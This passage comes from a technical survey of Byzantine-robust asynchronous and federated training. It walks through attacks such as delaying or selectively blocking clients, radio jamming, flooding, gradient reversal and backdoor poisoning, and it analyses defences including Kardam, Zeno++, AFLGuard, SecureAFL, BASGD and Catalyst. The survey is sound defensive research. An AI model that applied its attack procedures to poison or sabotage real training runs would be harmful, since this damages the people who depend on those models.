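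This method also discounts late gradients. With β = 0.9, a gradient that arrives ten updates late gets 35% of the weight of a fresh one. But the total error has a limit that does not depend on the delays, because the running average lacks at most n − 1 gradients at any moment, each with a weight of at most 1 − β. Longer runs use a β closer to 1, which shrinks both the discount and the missing weight. A second version adds further averaging and a correction for noise. The main term in its guarantee falls as 1/√T, and the number of workers affects only a term that falls as 1/T.

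In simulations with five or seven workers classifying images of clothing, both ordered methods worked over a wider range of step sizes than the usual asynchronous methods did, whether or not the delays depended on the data. However, the delays were drawn from fixed distributions rather than chosen by an adversary. The theorems for data-dependent delays still require bounded gradients and workers that all sample the same data.

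### When workers hold different data

If each worker has its own data, an adversary does not need to read any message. It can select data by selecting the sender.

The four honest clients in the earlier example have the data points 0, 0, 0 and 10, for which the best common answer is 2.5. If the adversary slows the fourth client so that it reports once for every five reports from each of the others, asynchronous SGD with a small fixed step size settles near 10/16 ≈ 0.63. No message is lost and the server applies each one in full, but the fourth client has a sixteenth of the influence instead of a quarter.

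Mishchenko and colleagues describe an extreme case in which only the first worker's loss depends on the model. Progress then depends entirely on how fast that worker reports, and with arbitrary delays it might report only once. They therefore assume that no worker's gradient differs from the average gradient by more than ζ. Their guarantee when workers hold different data has the same terms as before plus an error floor proportional to ζ², which more training does not remove. In the example with four clients, ζ² is 56. If the adversary silences the fourth client completely, x settles at 0, where the squared gradient is only 6.25, so a guarantee of this kind does not rule out ignoring a client.

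Koloskova and colleagues avoid the floor by having the server draw the next client at random from all clients, including busy ones, whenever a gradient arrives. Extra jobs wait in a queue. Every client thus receives an equal share of the jobs, and a fixed step size leads to the right answer even if some clients are systematically slower. Koloskova and colleagues note that a step size that shrinks with staleness would bring the bias back.

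This fairness makes training depend on the slowest client again. Suppose there are 100 clients and the server keeps ten jobs open. If the adversary holds back everything one client sends, that client still receives one job in a hundred. After about 1,000 jobs, all ten open jobs are assigned to that client, and training stops until the adversary lets a message through. Mishchenko and colleagues make the related objection that the method puts the same load on the slowest client as training in rounds does.

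Maranjyan likewise finds that discarding very late gradients works when workers share the same data but fails when they do not. The remedy is to buffer gradients from fast workers so that they do not outweigh those from slow workers. But even with a buffer, if some data exist on only one machine, an adversary that delays that machine's messages can force the server to either wait or train without its data.

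Slow machines may hold unusual data even without an adversary. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) simulates this by giving much longer delays to clients with certain kinds of data, so that only slow clients hold those kinds.

### When a late message is a lost one

The rule that every honest message must eventually arrive protects training only if the server uses messages that arrive late, and in many methods it does not.

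- Koloskova and colleagues describe federated systems that train in rounds, invite more clients than they need, wait for perhaps 80% of them and discard the rest. An adversary can exclude a client from such a system by slowing it just enough to put it among the last fifth.
- *Ringmaster ASGD* ignores every gradient whose staleness exceeds a threshold R, chosen to minimise training time. If R is 50 and the server makes ten updates a second, a delay of just over five seconds destroys a gradient. Because R counts updates and not seconds, a Byzantine worker can also push honest gradients past it by flooding the server with its own.
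- In the variant by Alistarh and colleagues, a gradient loses all effect if the adversary holds it until the next epoch.
- A message that arrives after the run has ended has no effect under any method.

In these cases, an adversary that can only delay messages is as powerful as one that can delete them.

### Silencing five clients

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, measured the effect of selectively deleting clients' messages. Their adversary tries to ruin a model's accuracy on one category while preserving its accuracy on the others. In one experiment, 60 clients trained a model to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, with ten chosen at random to take part in each of 300 rounds. Only 15 clients had examples of the target category.

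The adversary first has to find out which clients matter. If the traffic is encrypted, it proceeds as follows.

1. It joins the training as an ordinary client, so it receives the shared model in every round.
2. It measures the model's loss on its own examples of the target category before and after the round.
3. It credits the improvement to every client that took part, which it can tell from the network traffic.
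4. It averages each client's credit over the rounds, and blocks all further updates from the clients with the highest averages.

If the traffic is unencrypted, the adversary can test each client's update separately. In the experiments with encryption, the adversary began blocking at round 30 and kept refining its list afterwards.

The table shows the final accuracy on one target category when the adversary blocked five clients. In the lower half, five other clients also poisoned their updates by relabelling their examples of the target category and multiplying the resulting updates by ten.

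| Attack | Defence | Unencrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87% | 87% |
| Blocking | None | 17% | 22% |
| Blocking | Resampling | 96% | 97% |
| Blocking and poisoning | None | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning | Clipping | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning | Resampling | 3% | 5% |
| Blocking and poisoning | Both | 94% | 95% |

Encryption gave little protection, because the adversary only needs to know who is sending and how the shared model changes. The attack is also easy to overlook, because accuracy over all 14 categories fell only from 96% to 91% when traffic was unencrypted.

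The attack depends on blocking the right clients. In a separate test with 200 rounds and encrypted traffic, blocking five selected clients cut accuracy on the target category from 53% to 6%, while blocking five random ones left it at 54%. Guarantees based only on the number of missing messages do not capture this difference. A server that tolerates f = 5 faulty clients out of 60 would wait for 55 updates and proceed without the other five, and all 55 would be honest.

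The drop from 87% to 17% is one of the more severe results. When Severi and colleagues used images of clothing instead, blocking five of the 15 relevant clients with unencrypted traffic lowered accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the target category.

In the resampling defence, the server runs the same procedure as the adversary to find the clients that help the target category, then doubles their chance of selection, so the ten relevant clients that can still get through take part more often. Clipping limits the enlarged poisoned updates. Neither defence worked alone against the combined attack, because clipping does not replace the missing data and resampling does not limit the poisoned updates.

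Resampling raised accuracy above the original 87% because the category was rare to begin with. Severi and colleagues note that resampling can help even without an attack, so the gain combines recovery from the attack with an improvement the server could have had anyway. The server must also know which category to protect and hold examples of it. Some relevant clients must still get through, because no sampling scheme can recover data that never arrive. In tests where the adversary tried to block all 15 relevant clients, accuracy on the target category fell to zero on the encyclopaedia data.

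### Jamming a training run over 5G

An attacker near a client can disrupt its radio link without breaking into any machine. Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) tested this in *FLINT* on a 5G network with three clients. Their attacker listens to the base station's unencrypted scheduling messages to infer what type of neural network a client is training, then jams that client's transmissions to the server. The tests covered a convolutional network, common in image recognition, and a recurrent network, designed for sequences.

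When the server trained in rounds, it had to wait for the jammed client:

| Training in rounds | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Average round without jamming | 44 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Average jammed round | 243 seconds | 195 seconds |
| Increase in total training time | 152% | 157% |
| Final accuracy without jamming | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Final accuracy with jamming | 89.4% | 90.5% |

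Rounds returned to their normal length as soon as the jamming stopped. The attack cost time but hardly any accuracy.

With asynchronous training, the server kept updating the model, but jamming increased the loss. A short burst of jamming raised the convolutional network's test loss to about 4, but the loss recovered within a few updates. Continuous jamming raised the loss by 6.66 compared with an undisturbed run. For the recurrent network, the attacker jammed only updates 39 to 45, but the loss kept rising until about update 60. It then fell, and the final accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 62.8% without jamming.

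Shuvo and colleagues attribute the higher loss to stale and partial updates and, under continuous jamming, also to fewer updates getting through. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of delay. It also had only three clients, so jamming one affected a third of them, a larger share than the five of 60 that Severi and colleagues blocked.

The rise in loss is consistent with the guarantees that do not depend on the longest delay. For a suitably chosen step size, those guarantees limit an average over the whole run, so the model can still be much worse for a while. An attacker who can choose when to jam messages can exploit this with a burst shortly before the end of a run, which leaves no time to recover.

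## Checking each update as it arrives

A server running asynchronous SGD receives updates one at a time, so it cannot use the aggregation rules described earlier. It can instead check each update using what workers sent in the past or a gradient it computes from trusted data.

### Kardam: comparing a worker with its past

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, introduced Kardam, the first method for asynchronous SGD with Byzantine workers. It relies on smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model changes the gradient only a little. Each worker p has a smoothness coefficient, which divides the change between its last two gradients by the change in the model:

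$$\hat{K}_p = \frac{\|g_p - g_p^{\text{prev}}\|}{\|x_p - x_p^{\text{prev}}\|}$$

The server calculates a similar coefficient for each arriving gradient, using the last gradient it applied. It rejects the new gradient if this coefficient is above the (n − f)/n quantile of the workers' coefficients. With ten workers and f = 3, the cutoff is the seventh-lowest value. In the earlier example where every data point is 4, the gradient is x − 4, so every honest worker has a coefficient of 1. A worker that multiplies its gradients by −10 has a coefficient of 10.

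Kardam's second filter deals with flooding. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that no method can succeed if delays are unlimited and the server accepts any number of gradients in a row from one worker, because a fast Byzantine worker could then supply every update. The filter checks each new gradient together with the last 2f accepted ones, and rejects it if any f workers would together account for more than f of these 2f + 1 gradients. This ensures that at least f + 1 of every 2f + 1 consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers.

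Under this rule, no worker can appear twice on the list, because it and any f − 1 others on the list would then account for f + 1 gradients. The Byzantine workers may stay silent, so training can continue only if n − f ≥ 2f + 1, or n > 3f. With f = 3, any seven accepted gradients in a row must come from seven different workers, so a fast worker has to wait for six others before the server accepts its next gradient. This brings back much of the waiting that asynchronous SGD was meant to remove. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that workers may end up taking turns, and Bouhata and colleagues consider the filter too harsh for asynchronous systems.

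Finally, Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight that falls with its staleness τ, such as e<sup>−0.2τ</sup>. With this weight, a gradient 12 updates old is scaled to 9% of its original size. In a test with an average staleness of 12 and no attackers, training diverged without such weights. However, the weights bias the model if lateness depends on the data, as the previous section explained.

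The theorem requires n > 3f + 1 and honest workers whose gradients are right on average. Damaskinos and colleagues describe the result as almost sure convergence, but their bound on the average squared gradient contains an error floor:

$$(\sigma\sqrt{d} + KD)^2$$

Here dσ² limits the variance of an honest gradient, and K limits how quickly the true gradient changes with the model. D is the distance from the origin beyond which the loss must slope down towards the origin. At a distance D from a minimum, the gradient's norm is at most KD, so the bound allows training to stall about that far from the minimum.

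### Does Kardam separate honest gradients from false ones?

Smoothness is weak evidence that a worker is honest, because a worker that sends the same false vector every time has a coefficient of zero by the formula above. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) applies the same idea to models sent by Byzantine servers, and adds a second filter because a well-crafted false model can pass the first.

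Honest workers can also fail the test. Damaskinos and colleagues note that the filter rejects fast workers that reach a more curved region of the loss before the others, and slow ones that are still in such a region after the others have left. Sampling noise can also inflate an honest worker's coefficient when the model moves only slightly between gradients. Suppose the data points are 2, 4 and 6, and an honest worker draws the 2 at x = 4.42 and the 6 at x = 4.08. Its gradients are 2.42 and −1.92, a change of 4.34 over a distance of 0.34, so its coefficient is 12.8, higher than the 10 of a worker that multiplies the true gradient by −10.

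Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, argue that Kardam assumes too weak an adversary. They object that Kardam requires the server to know who sent each gradient, which is a problem in open systems but not where workers sign their messages. They also say that Kardam assumes a limit on how many Byzantine gradients arrive in a row. This is partly a misreading, because Kardam's second filter enforces that limit on the gradients it accepts, whatever arrives. In their test, Kardam rejected nearly 99% of honest gradients, but four or eight of the ten workers were Byzantine, more than the third that Kardam's guarantee allows.

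*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) reports a test that is harder to dismiss, because only 3 of the 30 workers were Byzantine. Those three multiplied their gradients by −10. The table shows the share of gradients Kardam rejected for different values of f.

| f assumed by the server | Sender | Rejected by the frequency filter | Rejected by the smoothness filter | Total |
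|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Honest | 10.15% | 40.97% | 51.12% |
| 3 | Byzantine | 10.77% | 40.31% | 51.08% |
| 8 | Honest | 28.28% | 28.26% | 56.53% |
| 8 | Byzantine | 28.38% | 28.06% | 56.44% |
| 14 | Honest | 85.13% | 3.94% | 89.07% |
| 14 | Byzantine | 84.83% | 4.26% | 89.08% |

Damaskinos and colleagues found that Kardam rejected every Byzantine gradient when 3 of 10 workers were Byzantine. In a later test under the same attack, Kardam was as likely to accept a Byzantine gradient as an honest one, and training did not converge. Xie and colleagues also found that Kardam rejected every Byzantine gradient in their test, but it rejected almost every honest one too. The results conflict on how much Kardam rejects, but neither later test found that it could distinguish Byzantine gradients from honest ones.

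### Zeno++: comparing with a trusted gradient

Zeno++ uses a small dataset that the server trusts, and judges each update as follows.

1. The server computes a gradient v on a batch of trusted data. It refreshes v regularly, for example after every k updates.
2. When a worker's vector arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v. Call the result g.
3. The server calculates a score, where γ is the step size:

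$$\gamma\,\langle v, g\rangle - \rho\,\|g\|^2$$

4. If the score is at least −γε, the server applies g. Otherwise it discards it.

The first term estimates how much a step along g would reduce the loss on the trusted data. A larger ρ makes the test stricter, and a larger ε makes it more lenient. Because g and v have the same length, the test depends only on the angle between them for a given v. With the values in the experiments (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1), g passes if the cosine of that angle is at least 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². When v is long, the angle must be less than about 90 degrees. Once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, even the exact opposite of v passes, though the steps are then short.

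This test does not compare workers with one another, so it needs no honest majority, and false identities do not make it easier to pass. In training by rounds, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) uses a trusted loss function to rank all clients' updates, and needs only one honest client per round. An asynchronous server checks each update as it arrives and has no others to rank it against, so Zeno++ uses a fixed threshold. The success of Zeno++ does not contradict Damaskinos and colleagues' impossibility argument, which does not cover a server with its own data.

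Xie and colleagues prove that, after T accepted updates, the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{F(x_0) - F^*}{\alpha\sqrt{\gamma}\,T} + \frac{\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha}\,O(k^2 V_1 + V_3 + \varepsilon)$$

F(x₀) − F\* is the excess loss at the start, V₁ bounds the squared length of gradients, and V₃ bounds the squared difference between the trusted gradient and the true one. The constant α is related to ρ. The theorem does not limit workers' delays or the number of Byzantine workers.

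Xie and colleagues conclude that the error vanishes as 1/√T if the step size shrinks suitably, but this holds only if α stays fixed. The theorem requires ρ to be at least α√γ, while even an exact copy of v fails the test if ρ exceeds γ(1 + ε/‖v‖²). As γ shrinks, α must therefore shrink too, and an error floor remains that depends on how well the trusted data represent the rest. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how many updates the server accepts. If every worker is Byzantine, the server may accept none, leaving the model unchanged.

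In the Zeno++ experiments on CIFAR-10, the server held 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, and ten workers held the rest between them. Zeno++ still made reasonable progress when eight workers multiplied their gradients by −10, although it rejected about half of the honest gradients. Training on the server's trusted images alone did much worse, so the server was learning from the workers.

### When a stale gradient and a false one get the same score

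In the earlier example with workers A, B and C, every data point is 4 and the step size is 0.3. At second 70, C's gradient of 6 arrived when x was 4.08 and pushed x down to 2.28. A server running Zeno++ with 4 as its trusted data point would have had v = 0.08 at that moment, so it would have shortened C's gradient from 6 to 0.08 and moved x by only 0.024.

Now suppose the server starts checking only after C's update, when x is 2.28 and v is −1.72. At second 75, B sends a gradient of 0.42, which it computed at x = 4.42. B is honest, but x has since fallen below 4, so B's gradient now points the wrong way. A Byzantine worker sends 17.2, which is −10 times the current gradient.

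| Sender | Vector sent | After rescaling | Score with ρ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, honest but stale | 0.42 | 1.72 | −0.89 |
| Byzantine worker | 17.2 | 1.72 | −0.89 |

With ε = 0.1 the threshold is −0.03, so the server rejects both updates. This is right for the model, since either update would push x further from 4, but it doesn't show whether the sender is Byzantine. If the server kept a record of rejections and excluded the workers with the most, it could exclude honest workers for being slow. An adversary that controls delays could also get honest updates rejected by holding them until the model had moved. Damaskinos and colleagues remark that asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behaviour.

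### AFLGuard: limiting the distance from the trusted gradient

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, also compute a gradient v on trusted data, but accept an update g without rescaling it if

$$\|g - v\| \le \lambda\,\|v\|$$

This tests direction and length together. In the example above, with λ = 1.5, the limit is 1.5 × 1.72 = 2.58. The Byzantine vector of 17.2 is 18.92 away from v, so the server rejects it. B's stale gradient is only 2.14 away, so the server accepts it even though it points the wrong way. The server would also accept 0.42, or anything up to 0.86, from a Byzantine worker.

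Whenever λ is above 1, the server accepts −(λ − 1)v, which points opposite to v. The experiments used λ = 1.5 or 1.8, so a Byzantine client could send the trusted gradient reversed and scaled to half or four-fifths of its length. The strongest attack tested adapts a method designed for synchronous training and may not find this vector.

Fang and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the expected loss has a single valley, that all clients and the server draw their data from the same distribution, and that v is up to date. With high probability,

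$$\|x_t - x^*\| \le (1-q)^t\,\|x_0 - x^*\| + \frac{4\eta\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)}{q}$$

where x\* is the best model and η the step size. Γ shrinks as the trusted dataset grows, so more trusted data bring the final model closer to x\*. The bound is useful only if q is positive, and the formula for q makes this impossible when λ is 1 or more. The guarantee therefore does not cover the settings in the experiments. Lowering λ is not an easy remedy, because at λ = 0.5 the server rejected many honest updates and the error was large. Fang and colleagues also say that the required amount of trusted data does not depend on the number of parameters. In their own linear-regression example, however, q is positive only with more than a thousand trusted examples per parameter, while the test used 100 examples in total.

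AFLGuard nevertheless did well in the tests. On CIFAR-10, 8 of the 40 clients were malicious and the server had 100 trusted images, half of them from one class. AFLGuard's test error was 26% without an attack and at most 36% under any of five attacks. Zeno++ had a test error of 41% without an attack and up to 82% under the same five attacks.

### What trusted data cost

The server need not use much data or computation. In the Zeno++ experiments, it processed 128 images every ten updates, while the workers processed 128 for every update. Fang and colleagues suggest that Google could collect a trusted dataset for its phone keyboard from its own employees. Their count of 100 examples somewhat understates the data they used, because they tuned λ on another 200 examples drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data.

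Biased data can be a bigger problem than scarce data. Fang and colleagues varied the share of trusted images that showed one particular digit, and measured the test error on handwritten digits:

| Share showing one digit | Zeno++, no attack | Zeno++, adaptive attack | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unbiased) | 5% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
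| 60% | 10% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| 80% | 55% | 88% | 6% | 10% |
| 100% | 88% | 90% | 11% | 12% |

With strongly biased data, Zeno++ fails even without an attack, because many honest updates no longer point in roughly the same direction as v. Surprisingly, AFLGuard works when every trusted image shows the same digit. A likely reason is that λ = 1.5 lets any vector up to half the length of v pass, whatever its direction, so the test works partly as a limit on length. If so, the value of λ that lets AFLGuard tolerate biased data is also the reason its theorem does not apply.

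Whether trusted data defeat the purpose of federated learning depends on why the data are distributed. If the aim is to keep clients' data private, the server can use examples from paid volunteers without exposing any client's data. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a few trusted workers could upload their data with added noise. Yang and Li object that storing training data on the server increases the risk of privacy leaks and may create legal risks. This objection is strongest for hospitals, where the server's operator may have no right to hold any patient's records.

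Trusted data can make it harder to learn from data that the server lacks. In the earlier example, four honest clients hold 0, 0, 0 and 10. If every trusted data point is 0, then at x = 2, v is 2 and the fourth client's gradient is −8, so Zeno++ and AFLGuard both reject it. The model moves towards 0 instead of the best common answer, 2.5, and the server could have found 0 without any clients. Clients are most useful when the trusted data are good enough to recognise helpful updates but too few to train a good model, as in the digit test, where the server's 100 examples alone gave an error of 21%.

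Someone also has to ensure that the trusted data are clean. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if an attacker has poisoned those data.

### SecureAFL: estimating the missing updates

*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for trusted data by reconstructing what the other clients would send now. When client i's update arrives, the server does the following.

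1. It calculates the client's smoothness coefficient by Kardam's formula and accepts the update if the coefficient is no higher than the 80th percentile of all coefficients recorded so far.
2. It estimates a current update for every other client k:

$$\hat{g}_k = g_k^{\text{last}} + H_k\,(x - x_k^{\text{last}})$$

Here H<sub>k</sub> describes how the client's gradient changes with the model. The server approximates H<sub>k</sub> from past changes because computing it exactly would take too long.

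3. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates and, if accepted, the new update, and applies the result. A rejected update therefore still triggers a step, based on the estimates alone.

In the three-worker example, C's gradient was 6 at x = 10, and H is 1. When x is 4.08, the estimate is 6 + (4.08 − 10) = 0.08. This exactly matches the gradient C would compute at that point, because the loss is a parabola. The estimates are much rougher for a neural network. On images of clothing, their average error was 81% of the true update's length early in training and 59% later.

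The guarantee requires fewer than (n − 1)/2 Byzantine clients and limits on delays, on the estimation error and on the size of every vector that enters the median. It does not hold in an asynchronous network, where delays have no limit. The average squared gradient also has an error floor, which grows with the differences between clients' data, the sampling noise, the estimation error and the square of the longest delay.

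Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. They gave Zeno++ and AFLGuard 100 trusted images drawn evenly from all clients' data. The table shows the test error.

| Attack | Kardam | Zeno++ | AFLGuard | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Reversed gradients | 33% | 33% | 37% | 29% |
| Random noise | 45% | 33% | 37% | 30% |
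| Min-Max, which stays close to the honest updates | 82% | 34% | 39% | 32% |
| Adaptive | 87% | 32% | 37% | 35% |

SecureAFL, which uses no trusted data, did best against most attacks, though Zeno++ did slightly better against the adaptive one. Zeno++ also beat AFLGuard in every comparison, so biased trusted data probably explains much of AFLGuard's lead in the earlier tests. SecureAFL's advantage was larger against backdoor attacks, which succeeded at most 10% of the time against it, compared with up to 54% against Zeno++ and 32% against AFLGuard.

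On images of clothing under the adaptive attack, the full method had an error of 18%. The smoothness filter without the estimates had an error of 90%, no better than guessing among the ten classes, and the estimates and the median without the filter did equally badly.

One drawback of SecureAFL is that the server must store a history for every client. For a model with 72 billion parameters, keeping three changes for each of 50 clients would mean storing more than ten trillion numbers. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates let the server infer more about each client than the client's updates alone would.

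An adversary that sends more than a fifth of all updates could also disable the filter on which the method depends. The server records every coefficient, including those of rejected updates, so the adversary can push the 80th percentile as high as it likes. A single client could do this by flooding the server, even though it would still have only one entry in the median. The experiments did not test this, because the simulated server chose the next client at random and no client could send more than its share.

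## Limiting how much each worker can contribute

A single Byzantine worker can take over asynchronous training by flooding the server with updates. A defence must therefore either assume that few of the updates are Byzantine or prevent workers from gaining influence by sending updates more often.

### Byzantine workers and Byzantine updates

Guarantees for training in rounds assume a limit on the number of Byzantine workers. That is enough because each worker contributes one update per round. In asynchronous SGD, every update counts separately, so a worker's influence also depends on how often it sends them. Suppose nine honest workers each need a minute per gradient and a tenth worker is Byzantine. If the Byzantine worker keeps the same pace, it sends one in ten updates, but if it sends a made-up vector every second, it sends 60 of every 69.

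| | One false update a minute | One false update a second |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine share of workers | 10% | 10% |
| Byzantine share of updates | 10% | 87% |
| Staleness of an honest update | 9 | 68 |
| Average staleness of a Byzantine update | 9 | 0.15 |
| Average staleness of all updates | 9 | 9 |

Flooding makes most updates false and leaves the honest ones badly out of date. This does not show up in the average staleness, because the few stale honest updates are averaged with many fresh false ones. A server that takes smaller steps for stale gradients makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the honest steps and leaves the attacker's at almost full size.

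*Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) therefore counts Byzantine updates instead of Byzantine workers. This measures influence better, but a limit on Byzantine updates is harder to justify. An adversary has to pay for more machines or accounts, but one machine can send thousands of made-up vectors for almost nothing. In an asynchronous network, the adversary can also raise its share of updates by delaying honest ones. Unless the server has trusted data, it has to enforce a limit itself, as Kardam does by rejecting updates from workers that report too often.

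### BASGD: one buffer for several workers

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* proposes a method called BASGD, which collects updates until the server can compare them again.

1. The server sets up b buffers and assigns each worker to one of them.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the current model.
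3. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the b averages. It updates the model with the result and empties the buffers.

Workers never wait, but the server updates the model only when every buffer has filled. With 15 workers and five buffers, three workers share each buffer. A flooding worker can outweigh the two that share its buffer but cannot affect the other four buffers. In general, f Byzantine workers contaminate at most f buffers, so most of the buffers entering the median are honest if the number of buffers, b, is at least 2f + 1. Flooding does not make honest gradients stale either, because filling some of the buffers does not trigger an update.

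With a single buffer, BASGD is the same as plain asynchronous SGD, because every gradient fills the buffer and triggers an update. With n buffers, it waits for every worker. Yang and Li suggest 2f + 1 buffers for the median, the smallest number that works, because more buffers mean fewer updates. Using so few buffers makes aggregation less accurate, since no rule for n vectors can have a robustness coefficient κ below f/(n − 2f), as shown earlier. With 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, this limit is 0.5 if the rule aggregates every worker's vector, but 5 if it aggregates 11 buffers, five of them contaminated. Averaging within buffers offsets part of the loss by reducing the noise in the honest vectors.

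A buffer never fills if all its workers are silent, so the server runs a timer. If it has made no update for Δ seconds, it empties all buffers and spreads the workers that have recently responded evenly across them. Emptying the buffers prevents a Byzantine worker from contaminating both its old buffer and its new one in the same update. A badly chosen Δ therefore leaves the server's honest majority intact, but it can stop training. If an adversary delays messages so that fewer than b workers respond within Δ seconds, the server may keep discarding honest gradients without ever making an update.

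The convergence theorem sets a limit τ<sub>max</sub> on staleness and counts any worker that exceeds it as if it were Byzantine. The two groups together may contain at most r workers. If no true gradient is longer than g, the average squared gradient after T updates is at most of the order of

$$A_1 + \frac{1 + \tau_{\max}\, g\, A_2 \sqrt{r} + A_2^2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This leaves out the smoothness of the loss, the starting loss and a term that vanishes faster. A₂ limits the length of the aggregated vector. A₁ limits how much less progress that vector makes along the true gradient than the true gradient would. A₁ remains as an error floor. Yang and Li show that A₁ is at most g² under a mild condition. But the squared gradient never exceeds g², so the theorem is informative only for rules with a much smaller A₁.

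The theorem does not hold in an asynchronous network. With 15 workers in five buffers, the server can keep updating the model with gradients from one worker per buffer while an adversary holds back the other ten. The delays of those ten honest workers then exceed any τ<sub>max</sub>, but r can be at most two with five buffers.

Yang and Li tested BASGD on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, three or six of them Byzantine, and added random delays. BASGD still trained well when the Byzantine workers multiplied their gradients by −10, the attack that defeated Kardam. Against the attacks from "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires", it generally needed worker momentum to do well. Buffering added little time. A full run took 1,172 seconds with plain asynchronous SGD and between 1,191 and 1,289 seconds with BASGD and momentum, depending on the rule.

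However, these experiments did not test flooding. In the run for which Yang and Li counted gradients, the three Byzantine workers sent 34,170 of 341,700, exactly one tenth, which matches their share of the workers.

### Catalyst: a minimum number of fresh updates

In BASGD, fast and slow workers can share a buffer, so gradients computed on different versions of the model end up in one average. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Catalyst, a method that keeps the versions separate and accepts only one update from each client per version.

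1. The server waits for 2f + 1 updates computed on the latest version. Clients that have already reported wait for the next one.
2. It shortens long updates to the median length, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group.
3. Updates may still arrive for one of the previous four versions. The server regroups each with the other updates for its own version, and discards it if it does not fit.
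4. The late updates that pass also change the next model, but with a weight that falls with their age. Late clients receive the latest model immediately.

Flooding does not work against Catalyst, because a client's second update for the same version has no effect. Catalyst also benefits from using late updates. Cox and colleagues compared it with a version of an older method, FLAME, that also waits for 2f + 1 updates but ignores late ones. Catalyst did better when f was small relative to the number of clients, because FLAME then ignored many slow clients. An adversary can still eliminate an update by delaying it for five versions.

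Cox and colleagues write that 2f + 1 clients are enough for Catalyst, but their comparison of methods lists its requirement as n > 3f. If Byzantine clients may stay silent, n > 3f is the correct condition, as it was for Kardam. With exactly 2f + 1 clients, a single silent one would stop training.

Like BASGD with the fewest possible buffers, Catalyst can end up with only one more honest update than Byzantine ones. With 40 clients and f = 10, the server waits for 21 updates, ten of which may be Byzantine, so κ cannot be below 10. The server could safely wait for 30 updates, which would reduce this lower bound to 1. Grouping updates by direction adds a risk if clients hold different data. If the 11 honest updates split into groups of six and five, ten identical Byzantine updates form the largest group.

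The experiments used 40 clients with different data. In the runs with an attack, ten of the clients were Byzantine and multiplied their updates by −10. The table gives the accuracy after 750 seconds for handwritten digits and 7,000 seconds for CIFAR-10. FedAsync is asynchronous federated learning without a defence.

| Method | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
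|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync | 62% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Kardam | 92% | 36% | 65% | 10% |
| BASGD | 67% | 82% | 43% | 39% |
| Catalyst | 89% | 92% | 65% | 69% |

Catalyst did better under attack than without one, and so did BASGD on digits, probably because of the settings. Cox and colleagues set f to zero in the runs without an attack, which gave BASGD one buffer and let Catalyst change the model after two updates. Such small samples are erratic when clients hold different data. Under attack, BASGD had 21 buffers and Catalyst waited for 21 updates. When it is unclear whether there is an attack, the server would have to use the larger numbers all the time.

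Catalyst also resisted a backdoor attack on the digits. The hidden trigger worked on 0.5% of images, compared with 13% with Kardam and 34% with BASGD. Cox and colleagues did not test small, coordinated shifts like those in "A Little Is Enough", which are harder to separate by direction.

### Weighting each worker by its number of updates

In Dahan and Levy's method, asynchronous robust μ²-SGD, the server updates the model each time a vector arrives and still compares vectors from all workers. It stores the latest vector from each worker and the number of updates that worker has sent. Each new vector replaces that worker's old one, and the server then applies a robust rule to all n stored vectors. The rule gives each vector a weight equal to its worker's number of updates.

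A worker's vector becomes more accurate as the worker processes more data, so the weights favour workers that have processed more. Suppose one honest worker has averaged 900 samples and another 100. The weighted average of their vectors is as accurate as an average of 1,000 samples, while the unweighted average is only as accurate as an average of 360.

For this to work, old gradients must remain useful after the model has changed. Each worker therefore computes two gradients on every new sample, g<sub>new</sub> at the current model and g<sub>old</sub> at the model it used last time. It then updates its vector d:

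$$d \leftarrow g_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right)(d - g_{\text{old}})$$

Here s is the number of samples so far. In the one-parameter model with data points 2, 4 and 6, suppose a worker first draws 2 at x = 10, so d = 8. It then draws 6 at x = 7, where g<sub>new</sub> is 1 and g<sub>old</sub> is 4. The new d is 1 + ½(8 − 4) = 3, which is exactly the gradient at x = 7 for the average of the two samples. Averaging the gradients 8 and 1 would have given 4.5, because the 8 was computed at x = 10. For other losses the correction is approximate, but it improves over time because the workers receive a running average of past models, which changes ever more slowly.

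Dahan and Levy extend the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median to weighted vectors. To improve either rule when few updates are Byzantine, the server then drops the vectors farthest from the rule's result until it has removed a share λ of the total weight, and averages the rest. The proven error bound is proportional to λ, but with a factor of at least 60, so the proof shows an improvement only if fewer than about one update in 120 is Byzantine. In the experiments, the extra step also helped when a much larger share of updates was Byzantine.

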